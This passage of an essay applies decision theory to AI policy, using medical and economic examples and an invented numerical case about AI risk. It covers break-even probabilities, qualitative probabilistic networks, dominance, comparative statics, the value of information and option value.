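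An informative test can still leave a decision unchanged. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes patients whose chest pain indicates a 90 percent chance of heart disease. A normal exercise test lowers that to 76 percent, but most doctors would start treatment at a probability well below that, so they would treat these patients whatever the result.

For a government, the equivalent of a test is a study, a trial or a period of waiting for more evidence. The term t then includes any harm during the delay. In the invented example, a study is worth doing only if its result could change the choice, so officials who would go ahead whatever it found should go ahead now.

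### Counting the same risk twice

The formula C / (eL) gives the wrong break-even probability if L already includes the probability of the harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues illustrate the mistake with rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. In a trial of patients who had already had a clot, 7.1 percent of those on a placebo had another, compared with 1.3 percent of those on the drug. Djulbegovic and colleagues put the relative reduction in clots at 81.2 percent and the added risk of major bleeding at 4.8 percent.

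Suppose a doctor counts a bleed as exactly as bad as a clot and asks how likely a clot must be to justify the drug. A careless use of the formula gives

0.048 / (0.812 × 0.071) = 83 percent.

Almost no patient would meet that threshold, because the doctor has included the 7.1 percent probability of a clot in the loss and would count it again as the patient's risk. Without it, the threshold is 0.048 / 0.812, or 5.9 percent. The average patient in the trial has a 7.1 percent risk, which is above the threshold, and should take the drug.

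The same mistake is easy to make with AI. In the invented example, an expert who puts the risk at 15 percent might report an "expected loss" of $15 billion. If an official uses that figure as L, the break-even probability comes out at 2 / (0.2 × 15), or 67 percent. The official then rejects the measure because the expert's 15 percent is lower. But the measure would prevent a fifth of that expected loss, or $3 billion, at a cost of $2 billion.

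The clot example also shows how much a threshold depends on values, even when patients agree on the medical facts. Most patients think a bleed is about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold from 5.9 to 4.4 percent. Some would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, and their threshold is 0.3 percent.

### Whether under-preparing costs more than over-preparing

Advocates of early preparation say that preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. In the rule's terms, they are claiming that B, the good done by acting when the harm is real, is much larger than H, the harm done by acting needlessly. If B is k times H, the break-even probability is 1 / (1 + k), which is 10 percent when k is 9 and 1 percent when k is 99. The argument supports acting on a small risk, but someone still has to show that the risk is above the break-even probability.

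Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies might release systems with dangerous abilities and no safeguards, and safety failures might occur in high-stakes settings. If it does not arrive until 2050, they argue, the early spending on staff and monitoring will still have been useful.

But money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. Badly designed regulation could also obstruct open-source development, leaving power with a few companies, or prevent people from using current AI tools for defense. Sarma and colleagues point out that these costs are spread out and slow to appear, while a disaster is vivid and easy to blame on a failure to prepare. Officials may therefore underestimate H.

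The first case is about testing and monitoring, for which H is small, while the second is largely about regulation, for which H could be large. Both can be right, and an official who accepts the first has no reason yet to support strict licensing of AI developers. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing actions that are useful across many possible futures, but this doesn't settle whether to adopt measures that would be valuable in some futures and harmful in others. For those, someone has to estimate B and H separately for each measure.

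Intuition is a poor substitute for those estimates. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of when doctors would treat suspected tuberculosis. The calculated break-even probability was around 2 to 3 percent, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20 to 50 percent. One likely reason is that they felt worse about harming a patient with an unnecessary drug than about letting the disease cause harm. By that calculation, the doctors were too reluctant to act, which is the opposite of the error Sarma and colleagues worry officials will make. De Rooij and colleagues caution that the calculation may leave out things that matter to doctors, such as pressure on scarce resources.

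### When the stakes seem unlimited

The break-even probability C / (eL) approaches zero as L grows. In the invented example, raising the loss from $100 billion to $10 trillion would lower the break-even probability to 0.1 percent, and raising it to $1,000 trillion would lower it to 0.001 percent. Some people count human extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived. With a loss that large, almost any precaution passes the break-even test, even if it is very expensive and very unlikely to work. Sarma and colleagues have this extreme in mind when they warn that the asymmetry argument can justify almost any spending.

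The objection is serious because the same argument can support opposite policies. One person could demand that companies stop developing AI because it might cause extinction, and another could demand that they hurry because AI might prevent a pandemic that would otherwise cause it. If only the size of the loss counts, the argument justifies both demands.

One reply is to count the side effects of the measure, including any chance that it brings about a catastrophe of its own. If the measure adds a probability q of a loss as large as L, it is worth taking only when peL > C + qL, or

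p > C / (eL) + q / e.

If q is 1 percent, the break-even probability in the invented example rises from 10 to 15 percent. More importantly, it can't fall below q / e, which is 5 percent here, however large L becomes. So even when the stakes are enormous, a measure is justified only if it prevents more risk than it creates. The weakness of this reply is that q is at least as hard to estimate as p, and opponents of a measure can invent a frightening side effect as easily as its supporters can invent a frightening risk.

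A second reply is to compare the measure with other uses of the money, since the threshold rule compares acting only with doing nothing. If the government could use the same $2 billion to prevent $3 billion of expected losses elsewhere, the measure has to prevent more than $3 billion, and its break-even probability rises to 15 percent. When two measures would reduce the chance of the same catastrophe, L multiplies the benefits of both, so the better one is whichever reduces the risk more for the same money, whatever the size of L.

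Each part of a package should prevent more in expected losses than it costs. Suppose the $2 billion measure consists of two programs costing $1 billion each, one preventing 18 percent of the loss and the other 2 percent. If the risk is 20 percent, the package prevents $4 billion of expected losses, twice its cost. But the second program prevents only $0.4 billion, so it should be dropped. The same reasoning applies to every dollar in Jones's model. Although everyone's life is at stake in the model, recommended spending stops at 15.8 percent of GDP because each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before.

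The remaining reply is to limit L. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that appeals to vast future populations "overshoot". A government that took them seriously might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. Voters would not accept this, so Shulman and Thornley recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which values a life by what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Someone who cares about future generations can object that a policy's unpopularity does not make extinction any less bad, but Shulman and Thornley claim only that democratic governments can't base policy on the larger figure and that ordinary analysis would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much.

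They estimate that a ten-year American program against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that reduction at $646 billion, counting only American lives, at $7 million each, and discounting heavily because the benefit comes later. By the same arithmetic, the program would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. The program can therefore be justified without an exact forecast of catastrophe, but only if it works about as well as they suppose, and they support that assumption mainly with their own judgment.

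Limiting L in this way also has a technical weakness. Economists usually infer the value of a life from what people pay to avoid very small risks, often around one in 10,000. At $10 million a life, the figure Jones uses, avoiding a risk of that size is worth $1,000. Scaled up proportionally, avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000, more than average annual output per person in the United States, and many people could not pay it. Shulman and Thornley's estimate is less affected by this problem because a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's chance of dying by only about one in 1,800.

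## When signs and rankings are enough to choose

The break-even rule requires numbers, but officials often know only the direction of each effect. They may be sure, for instance, that better security makes theft less likely without knowing by how much. Wellman (1988) set out rules for reasoning from this kind of knowledge in a computer science doctoral thesis, *Formulation of Tradeoffs in Planning Under Uncertainty*. Wellman drew a decision as a network of arrows, each with a plus or minus sign, and called it a qualitative probabilistic network.

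The sign of an effect holds in more situations than a numerical estimate of its size does. As Wellman points out, disease is bad for patients of every age and size, but how bad it is compared with the risks of surgery varies from patient to patient. A conclusion that follows from signs alone therefore usually holds even when people disagree about amounts.

### Multiplying and adding signs

For events that either happen or don't, A has a positive influence on B if A never makes B less likely, whatever else is true. In symbols,

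Pr(B | A, x) ≥ Pr(B | not A, x)

for every combination x of the other things that affect B. This is a demanding condition. Suppose safety tests prevent accidents at careful companies but cause them at careless ones, where managers treat a pass as permission to stop worrying. The influence of testing on accidents then has no single sign, and the analyst marks it "?". A negative influence reverses the inequality, and a zero influence means that the two sides are equal.

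The analyst finds the effect of one thing on another by multiplying the signs along each path between them and adding the results.

| Two signs | Multiplied along a path | Added across paths |
|---|---|---|
| + and + | + | + |
| − and − | + | − |
| + and − | − | ? |
| + and 0 | 0 | + |
| − and 0 | 0 | − |
| + and ? | ? | ? |

The multiplication rule follows from ordinary probability. If A affects C only through B, then

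Pr(C | A) − Pr(C | not A) = [Pr(B | A) − Pr(B | not A)] × [Pr(C | B) − Pr(C | not B)].

Each bracket has the sign of one arrow, so the sign of the left side is the product of the arrows' signs. The sign of a sum is less predictable, because a positive number plus a negative one can be positive or negative.

Wellman uses the heart drug digitalis to illustrate the problem. Digitalis reduces the conduction of electrical signals, which lowers the heart rate and helps patients whose hearts beat too fast. The signs on this path are −, + and −, which multiply to a plus. But digitalis also makes the heart muscle more likely to fire by itself, which raises the risk of a deadly rhythm. The signs on that path are +, + and −, which multiply to a minus. The total is "?", so the signs are not enough to decide whether to give the drug.

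### From eight strategies to three

Signs are more useful for eliminating options than for choosing among the good ones. *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Wellman, 2013, written in the 1980s) gives a medical example. A patient may have a disease. A treatment makes a cure more likely but can have side effects, and a test gives some indication of the disease but can cause complications. The doctor can test or not, and can treat always, never, only after a positive result or only after a negative one, which nominally makes eight strategies.

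Two of the options make no sense, because treatment would depend on the result of a test that nobody ran. In two more, the doctor runs the test and then treats everyone or no one regardless of the result, which adds the test's risk of complications without changing who gets treated.

Testing and treating only after a negative result is harder to eliminate, because no single alternative beats it in every situation. If the test misses most sick patients and the treatment is nearly harmless, treating the negatives is better than treating the positives (though treating everyone would be better still). Wellman eliminates it by comparing it with treating patients at random. Suppose the test comes back negative for 20 percent of sick patients and 90 percent of healthy ones. A doctor who skips the test and treats a random 20 percent of patients will treat as many of the sick as one who treats the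 negatives, and far fewer of the healthy. Treating at random is a mixture of treating everyone and treating no one, so it can't be better than both, and at least one of them must also beat treating the negatives.

Three strategies remain: do nothing, treat without testing, or test and treat the positives. Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds separate the cases where each of these is best, so numbers become necessary only at this stage.

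### Two decisions about model weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Suppose a company is considering better protection against theft of its weights. Protection makes theft less likely, theft makes criminal misuse more likely, and misuse is bad for the public, so this path is positive (− × + × − = +). Protection also makes it harder for rival developers to catch up, which leaves the company more time for safety work, so this second path is positive too. But protection costs money and slows down the company's own researchers, which makes a third path negative. Because the paths have different signs, the sign of the total is undetermined ("?").

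The signs still narrow the dispute, because both paths through theft favor protection and opponents have to argue that it costs too much. A lower bound on the harm may be enough to answer them. If protection costs $50 million and a theft would do at least $5 billion of harm, protection is worth buying as long as it lowers the chance of theft by more than one percentage point. A directional forecast that future models will be more dangerous in the wrong hands is also useful. If it is right, and protecting those models costs no more than it does now, the case for protection can only get stronger.

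Openly releasing the weights, so that anyone can download them, helps attackers, which leads to more successful attacks, and helps defenders, which leads to fewer. The total is again "?", but here a forecast of more capable models does not help determine the sign, because greater capability could strengthen both paths. People who agree that open models are about to become much more powerful can therefore disagree about whether to release them without either side making a mistake.

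Liu and Wellman (2013, originally 1998) describe a similar decision in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*. A flu shot makes flu less likely but pain more likely, and both are bad for the patient, so the sign of its overall effect is ambiguous, written "?". They warn that any larger question that depends on this one will also be ambiguous. Deciding whether to slow AI development is difficult for the same reason, because a slowdown would have both good and bad effects.

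Liu and Wellman's remedy uses numbers only where the signs conflict, and stops as soon as the answer is clear. In tests on thousands of randomly generated networks, their method processed about 70 to 85 percent of the variables a full calculation would require, a modest reduction. They also proved that in the worst case, resolving a conflict of signs is as hard as doing the full calculation.

### Strong and weak influences

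Sometimes a ranking of the effects is enough to resolve the conflict. *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (Renooij and van der Gaag 2013, originally 1999) divides influences into strong ones, which change a probability by at least a chosen cut-off δ, and weak ones, which change it by at most δ.

Their example concerns antibiotics and diarrhoea. Antibiotics cure typhoid fever, which causes diarrhoea, but they also disturb gut bacteria, which can cause it too. With ordinary signs, the total effect is "?", meaning it could go either way. If δ, the cutoff between weak and strong effects, is 0.30, the typhoid path has two strong steps and lowers the chance of diarrhoea by at least 0.30 × 0.30, or 9 percentage points. The gut path has two weak steps and raises the chance by at most 9 points. Overall, antibiotics do not make diarrhoea more likely, and they probably make it less likely.

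The same reasoning could settle an argument about open weights. If the attackers' and defenders' paths each had two steps, and experts judged both steps on the attackers' path strong and both on the defenders' path weak, they could conclude that releasing the weights would not reduce successful attacks. They wouldn't have to estimate any probabilities, because Renooij and van der Gaag expect experts to sort influences into strong and weak directly.

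The method fails if even one of the defenders' steps is strong. A strong step could pass on nearly all of a weak effect, so the defenders' path might lower the chance of an attack by as much as 30 percentage points, while the attackers' path might raise it by only 9. Renooij and van der Gaag accept that schemes of this kind are unlikely to resolve every conflict. The strengths may also differ between fields. A software company can send out a fix within days, but a new vaccine takes months, so release could be safe for one kind of model and dangerous for another.

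### Dominance

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every case considered and better in some, so a decision-maker can reject the dominated option without a forecast. For example, doing nothing dominates testing a patient and then withholding treatment whatever the result, because the patient goes untreated either way and doing nothing avoids the test's complications.

Few options are that clearly inferior. A weaker comparison, first-order stochastic dominance, is based on the chances of each result rather than on which option does better in each case. Option A dominates option B if, for every amount x, A is at least as likely as B to deliver more than x. Suppose a coin flip decides how many lives two programs save. Program A saves 10 on heads and 30 on tails, while program B saves 20 on heads and 5 on tails. B does better on heads, so A does not dominate it case by case.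 But A has an even chance of saving 10 or 30, and B has an even chance of saving 5 or 20, so A is the better choice for anyone who wants to save more lives. Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, proves that this holds however people value different amounts, provided they never prefer less to more.

The same comparison defines "sooner" exactly. A new timeline is sooner than an old one if it gives at least as high a chance of arrival by every date. An earlier median is not enough, as three invented timelines for AGI show.

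| Timeline | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
| Revision A | 30 percent | 60 percent | 95 percent |
| Revision B | 15 percent | 60 percent | 80 percent |

Both revisions have an earlier median than the original, but only revision A shifts the whole distribution earlier. Revision B makes AGI by 2030 less likely, so an emergency measure that is useful only if AGI arrives by then becomes less valuable, even though a forecaster could truthfully describe the revision as a move toward earlier dates.

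For quantities with more than two possible values, stochastic dominance also defines a positive influence: higher values of X must shift the whole distribution of Y upward. Carter (2022), in *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks*, found that researchers had long assumed they could reverse the direction of such an influence and keep its sign, which works for yes-or-no events but can fail otherwise. In one of Carter's examples, a probe measures a tank's temperature between 0 and 10 correctly, except that it occasionally breaks and gives a random reading between 5 and 10. Hotter tanks make higher readings more likely. But a reading of 4.5 means the temperature is 4.5, while a reading of 7 leaves a small chance that it is only 2, so the higher reading doesn't shift the whole distribution of temperature upward.

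Test scores for AI models could mislead in the same way. More capable models score higher, but if a few weak models have memorised the answers, a high score may leave open the possibility that a model is weak, which a middling score would rule out.

### When more danger calls for more effort

Dominance eliminates options, but many decisions are about how much of something to do. Economists can often tell whether the best amount will rise or fall when conditions change, even without knowing the amount itself. They call this monotone comparative statics.

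The basic theorem, which Sarver credits to a 1978 paper by Topkis, has one main condition. Let f(a, t) be the payoff from effort a when the danger is t. For any larger effort a′ and greater danger t′,

f(a′, t′) − f(a, t′) ≥ f(a′, t) − f(a, t).

If extra effort gains at least as much when the danger is greater, the best effort rises with the danger or stays the same. This is because, if a′ is the best effort at the lower danger, raising effort to a′ from any smaller amount loses nothing at that danger. By the condition, it also loses nothing at the higher danger, so no smaller effort can be better than a′ there.

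The theorem does not require smooth curves, so it also applies to a choice among hiring 0, 50 or 500 testers. If extra testers prevent more harm when models are more dangerous, a forecast of more dangerous models can't justify hiring fewer. It may not justify hiring more either, because 50 might still be the best of the three options.

*Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for greater danger never to call for less effort, whatever options are available. For a single kind of effort, the condition is that if more effort is worthwhile at one level of danger, it is still worthwhile at any higher level. The gain from more effort doesn't have to grow with the danger. With several kinds of effort, doing more of one must also not stop a worthwhile increase in another from being worthwhile. For example, if testing and security prevent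 the same accidents, greater danger might lead a government to expand testing so much that it should cut security.

*A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) relaxes the requirement when only two situations are being compared, such as a tax and a subsidy. The different kinds of effort then need to support each other only in some intermediate situation, such as having neither policy.

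A direction can therefore be useful even when the overall sign is unknown. In Wellman's digitalis example, calcium in the blood adds to the drug's dangerous effect. A doctor who doesn't know the best dose can still conclude that it is lower for patients with more calcium. Similarly, officials who can't agree on a budget for model security could still agree that it should rise if models become more dangerous.

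When the danger is uncertain, Sarver shows that the best level of effort still does not fall if the forecast shifts upward in the sense of stochastic dominance and extra effort brings a larger benefit when the danger is greater. Sarver's example of an investor shows why the second condition matters. The investor has 80 dollars, wants to reach 100, and places no value on money beyond that. An asset will either double or become worthless, and doubling is more likely. The investor should put in 20 dollars, just enough to reach 100 if the asset doubles. If the asset would triple instead of double, 10 dollars is enough, so the best investment halves even though the forecast for the asset has improved.

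Outreach to students is a similar case. A forecast that AI is coming sooner makes the danger more urgent, but the right response may be to spend less on outreach, because less of it would produce results in time.

*Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty* (1998) examines how far economists can relax their assumptions about payoffs if they make stronger ones about probabilities. For the investor, the kind of improvement matters. If the asset still either doubles or becomes worthless, but the chance of doubling rises from 40 to 60 percent, the best investment rises from nothing to 20 dollars.

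### How much a rough answer loses

Knowing that the best effort has risen does not tell anyone how much effort to make, but a rough estimate may be good enough. Suppose effort a is worth θa − a²/2, where θ measures how serious the problem is. An extra unit of effort brings in θ and costs a, so the best choice is a = θ, which is worth θ²/2. If someone chooses (1 + ε)θ instead, the payoff is

(θ²/2)(1 − ε²),

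so the share of the attainable value that they lose is ε².

| Effort compared with the best | Share of attainable value lost |
|---|---|
| 10 percent too high or too low | 1 percent |
| 50 percent too high or too low | 25 percent |
| None, or twice the best | 100 percent |
| Three times the best | 400 percent |

Small errors near the best choice reduce the payoff only slightly, because a smooth curve is nearly level at its peak. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, v. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) described such maxima as "inevitably quite flat". Pannell (2006), in *Thinking like an economist 24*, argues that this flatness matters greatly for risk management and for the value of research.

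The formula also gives an idea of how precise a forecast of θ must be. Suppose forecasters agree only on a range whose top is r times its bottom. A cautious planner can choose the effort that would lose the same share at either end, and that share is

((r − 1) / (r + 1))².

If the forecasters disagree by a factor of two, the planner loses at most 11 percent of the attainable value. If they disagree by a factor of ten, the loss could be 67 percent. With this payoff, a planner can tolerate the smaller disagreement but has good reason to try to narrow the larger one.

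A planner who overestimates θ by a factor of ten loses 81 times the attainable value, compared with 81 percent of it for one who underestimates θ by the same factor. This contradicts the usual claim that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. Because the result assumes that costs grow with the square of effort, it shows only that the claim can't be true of every kind of preparation.

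A choice that is close to the best one can still be much worse. A flood wall that is 10 percent too low may protect nothing when water comes over the top. A company that secures nine of the ten ways into its servers may lose much of the benefit if thieves can easily find the tenth.

### Where rankings go wrong

Ranking projects requires less information than valuing each one, and a ranking seems to be all a funder needs. Suppose a funder has a budget of 5 and is considering three projects.

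| Project | Value | Cost | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |

A is the most valuable single project, but it uses up the whole budget. B and C together cost the same as A and are worth 12, which is more than A is worth. A funder who knows only that A is better than B, and B better than C, can't tell that B and C are the right choice, because the ranking would be the same if B were worth 4 and C were worth 3, and then the right choice would be A.

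Ranking by value per unit of cost gives the right answer here, but not always. Without B, the funder would fund C first, have only 3 left, which is too little for A, and end up with a value of 5 instead of 10. This problem disappears if the funder can pay for part of a project and get a proportional part of its value.

Overlap can also change a ranking. If B and C protect against some of the same thefts, they might be worth only 9 together, and A would be the better choice again. Funders who divide research money between scenarios with early and late arrival dates have to account for overlap too, since some projects would be useful in both.

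A ranking is enough to choose between projects when they all cost the same and the benefit of each doesn't depend on which others are funded. A funder who can afford three should then take the top three, though the ranking won't show whether the third is worth its cost.

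## What a more precise forecast is worth

Better forecasts cost money, and the losses from waiting for one can exceed its price. An analyst can judge whether a forecast is worth having by estimating how much it would improve the decision on average. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information, and they can calculate it before they know what the forecast will be.

*Applied statistical decision theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) brought the method to business decisions, to judge whether a sample is worth collecting. Ronald Howard generalised it in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, using the example of a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Howard asked how much the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal its rivals' lowest bid. The company could then bid just below that figure, or stay out if the job would lose money.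 The information is worth the company's expected profit with it minus its expected profit without it.

### Three formulas

Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) distinguish three cases in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*. In the formulas below, V(a, x) is again the worth of option a when the unknown facts are x, and E is the probability-weighted average over whatever is still unknown.

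The value of perfect information is the gain from learning every unknown fact before choosing:

E[maxₐ V(a, x)] − maxₐ E[V(a, x)].

The first term is the average value of choosing the best option in each case. The second is the highest average value of any single option, because without the information a decision-maker has to make the same choice in every case.

The value of perfect information about one quantity, y, such as the date of AGI, leaves everything else uncertain:

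E[maxₐ E(V(a, x) | y)] − maxₐ E[V(a, x)].

For an imperfect study, the result of the study, z, takes the place of y:

E[maxₐ E(V(a, x) | z)] − maxₐ E[V(a, x)].

*Value of Information* (van Dorp and Mazzuchi, 2006) describes an investor who can buy a risky share, buy a safer one or use a savings account that pays $500. The risky share has the highest expected profit, $580. An investor who knew what the market would do would buy the risky share before a rise, for a profit of $1,500, and use the savings account otherwise. The chance of a rise is 50 percent, so this plan earns $1,000 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth $420, the difference between $1,000 and $580. Advice from an expert who is right 73 percent of the time is worth $242. No study can be worth more than perfect information, so an analyst can reject a study that costs more than that without estimating its accuracy.

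A study has value only if it could change the decision. In Jackson and colleagues' main example, halving air pollution from transport would prevent about 375 strokes a year, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 800. A government that thinks the policy is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year should reject it for now. More research is valuable to that government only because it might show that the number is above 500, since it would still reject the policy if the number turned out to be 200.

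### Pricing a forecast in the invented example

The safety measure in the invented example costs $2 billion and prevents 20 percent of a $100 billion loss, so its break-even probability is 10 percent. Suppose the government puts the risk at 15 percent. If it acts, it pays $2 billion and still has a 15 percent chance of losing $80 billion, for an expected loss of $14 billion. If it does nothing, the expected loss is $15 billion, so it should act.

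If the government knew for certain whether the harm was coming, it would buy the measure only when needed. It would then lose $82 billion in 15 percent of cases and nothing in the rest, or $12.3 billion on average. Perfect information is therefore worth $1.7 billion, all of which comes from not wasting $2 billion in the other 85 percent of cases.

Real studies only shift the probability. Ponssard's *A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form* describes a study by the probabilities it might lead to and the chance of each. Weighted by those chances, the probabilities must average to the original 15 percent. The table compares two studies, each with two equally likely results.

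| What the government learns | Probability of harm afterwards | Expected loss | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 percent | $14 billion | 0 |
| Result of a narrow study | 12 or 18 percent | $14 billion | 0 |
| Result of a wider study | 5 or 25 percent | $13.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Whether the harm will happen | 0 or 100 percent | $12.3 billion | $1.7 billion |

The narrow study is worth nothing here because 12 and 18 percent are both above the break-even probability. The wider study has an even chance of lowering the estimate to 5 percent. In that case, the government would save the $2 billion and accept an extra $1 billion of expected harm, for a net gain of $1 billion.

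A study that is worthless for one decision may be useful for another. For example, if the measure cost $3 billion, its break-even probability would be 15 percent, and the narrow study would be worth $0.3 billion.

Facts other than the risk can also be worth learning. Suppose the measure is equally likely to prevent 10 or 30 percent of the loss. The average is still 20 percent, so the expected loss from acting is still $14 billion. But if officials learned that the true figure was 10 percent, they would drop the measure. Learning the true figure is worth $0.25 billion, more than the narrow study of the risk.

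Officials can also gain from using the uncertainty they already have. Analytica's *Expected value of information*, a guide to decision software, defines the "expected value of including uncertainty" as the gain from planning with a whole distribution instead of its middle value. When the chance of harm is 15 percent, the middle value is "no harm". An official who planned for that would do nothing and face an expected loss of $15 billion instead of $14 billion. Accounting for the 15 percent chance is therefore worth $1 billion, twice as much as the wider study, and requires no research.

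By these formulas, information can never have a negative value, because a decision-maker can always ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that the calculated value is an upper limit on what people gain in practice, since they may give the information too much or too little weight.

### The cost of waiting

The table doesn't account for how long the studies take. If the wider study takes a year and a third of the risk falls in that year, a government that waits for the result has no protection against that third.

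Half the time the estimate drops to 5 percent. The government never buys the measure, and its expected loss is $5 billion. The other half of the time the estimate rises to 25 percent, and the expected loss has three parts:

- harm in the first year, before the measure is in place: 8.33 percent of $100 billion, or $8.33 billion
- the measure itself, which the government buys only if the harm has not already happened: 91.67 percent of $2 billion, or $1.83 billion
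- harm after the first year: 16.67 percent of $80 billion, or $13.33 billion.

These add up to $23.5 billion. Averaging that with $5 billion gives an expected loss of $14.25 billion for waiting, against $14 billion for acting now, because the year without protection costs more than the study is worth. Waiting would be better only if less than about 22 percent of the risk fell in that year.

If the government could get half its money back by cancelling, it could buy the measure now, run the study, and cancel if the estimate fell to 5 percent. The expected loss would be about $13.8 billion, lower than for either of the other options. A refund clause may therefore be worth more than a faster study.

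### Which mistake can be undone

Economists have studied the value of waiting since the 1970s, at first for decisions about when to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that a choice that can't be undone has an extra drawback, because it removes the chance to use what people learn later. The value of keeping that chance is called option value, or quasi-option value in environmental economics.

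The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the value of waiting for information with the example of a forest that a government can clear for farming now, clear later or keep. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic material and 60 if it doesn't. Waiting and then clearing it is worth 140 in either case. If the two outcomes are equally likely, committing now to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average. But a government that waits to find out can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't, which is worth 230 on average. Clearing the forest now is therefore justified only if doing so is worth more than 230, rather than 190.

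The same reasoning can count against a precaution. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) compares the forest problem with work by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck on companies that can't recover the money they invest. For these companies, the irreversible step is spending, so waiting is valuable. The OECD notes that climate policy combines both problems, because governments can't recover what they spend on cutting emissions and can't easily reverse the warming if they delay.

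In the invented example, too, the government can't recover its $2 billion, which is a reason to wait, and can't undo harm in the first year, which is a reason to hurry. People who invoke irreversibility on only one side of a dispute about AI leave out half of the calculation. A company can't recall a model's weights once it publishes them, which favours waiting. But a government gains little by waiting to hire ten testers, because it can let their contracts lapse.

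*Information and the concept of option value* shows that, when the choice is between developing fully and not at all, option value can't exceed the value of the information that might arrive. If nobody will learn anything, there is no reason to wait. Evidence on the size of option value is thin and mixed. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more before deciding was worth over 75 percent of what respondents would pay for the improvement.

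Waiting also has to produce the information. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note that Arrow and Fisher assumed knowledge would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. With a new technology, people may learn mostly by using it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning. Wider use reveals a technology's effects but can't be reversed, while waiting delays the benefits but reveals some dangers that become visible only after enough time has passed.

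In one model of regulation, the company knows at least as much as the regulator but cares less about harm to others, or gains more than society does if the technology succeeds. The regulator can provably get the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology can grow in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. If the company stays below the cap, it does so because of something it knows or expects to learn, and the public also benefits from that caution. The result assumes that the regulator can monitor and enforce the cap.

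A small trial can sometimes produce the information without a full commitment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares a business's choices to adopt AI now, run a pilot or wait. A pilot costs less than adoption, the company learns something from it about its own operations, and the larger decision stays open. But the paper repeats a warning from the management literature that a sequence of decisions is not automatically an option. The company must be able to take the later step, and its losses must be limited until then. A government that plans to "regulate later if necessary" has an option only if it will still have the staff, legal powers and time to do so.

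Sometimes the decision is when to pause development and learn. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in AI development used for safety research. An earlier pause protects more of the development that follows. A later pause is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and the knowledge from an early pause would become outdated. Even then, the losses during the unprotected period may be too great.

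### Questions that would change people's minds

Whoever pays for a forecast must first choose the question. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for events that would greatly change that estimate. They turned the answers into 75 questions with definite outcomes.

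Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. McCaslin and colleagues combined these estimates into a score. An event gets a low score if it almost certainly won't happen or if it would barely change the forecaster's view.

They compared 13 of the new questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those due between 2050 and 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but that result was not statistically significant. The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.3 percent of the maximum possible. The best popular question scored 0.3 percent.

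These results suggest that popular questions are a poor guide to what would change people's minds, but the results come from only eight forecasters, all fairly sceptical about AI risk. The method was also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend asking fewer questions per interview and trying AI to write them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) has a similar aim. It instructs AI models to write subquestions that would improve the main forecast and whose answers are not almost certain in advance.

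McCaslin and colleagues call their score "value of information", but it measures the expected change in a belief, not the improvement in a decision, and the two can differ widely. In the invented example, a question that moved the government's estimate from 60 percent to either 30 or 90 would score well but be worth nothing for the decision, because the government would act either way. A question that moved the estimate from 11 percent to either 9 or 13 would be worth $100 million.

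Their measure still suits someone who wants to understand the risk, or who doesn't yet know what decisions will come up. Jackson and colleagues also use a separate definition for estimation problems, in which the value of information is how much it reduces uncertainty. A government considering a particular policy needs the definition for decisions. It could use the same interviews, but it should ask what would move each expert across the policy's break-even probability.

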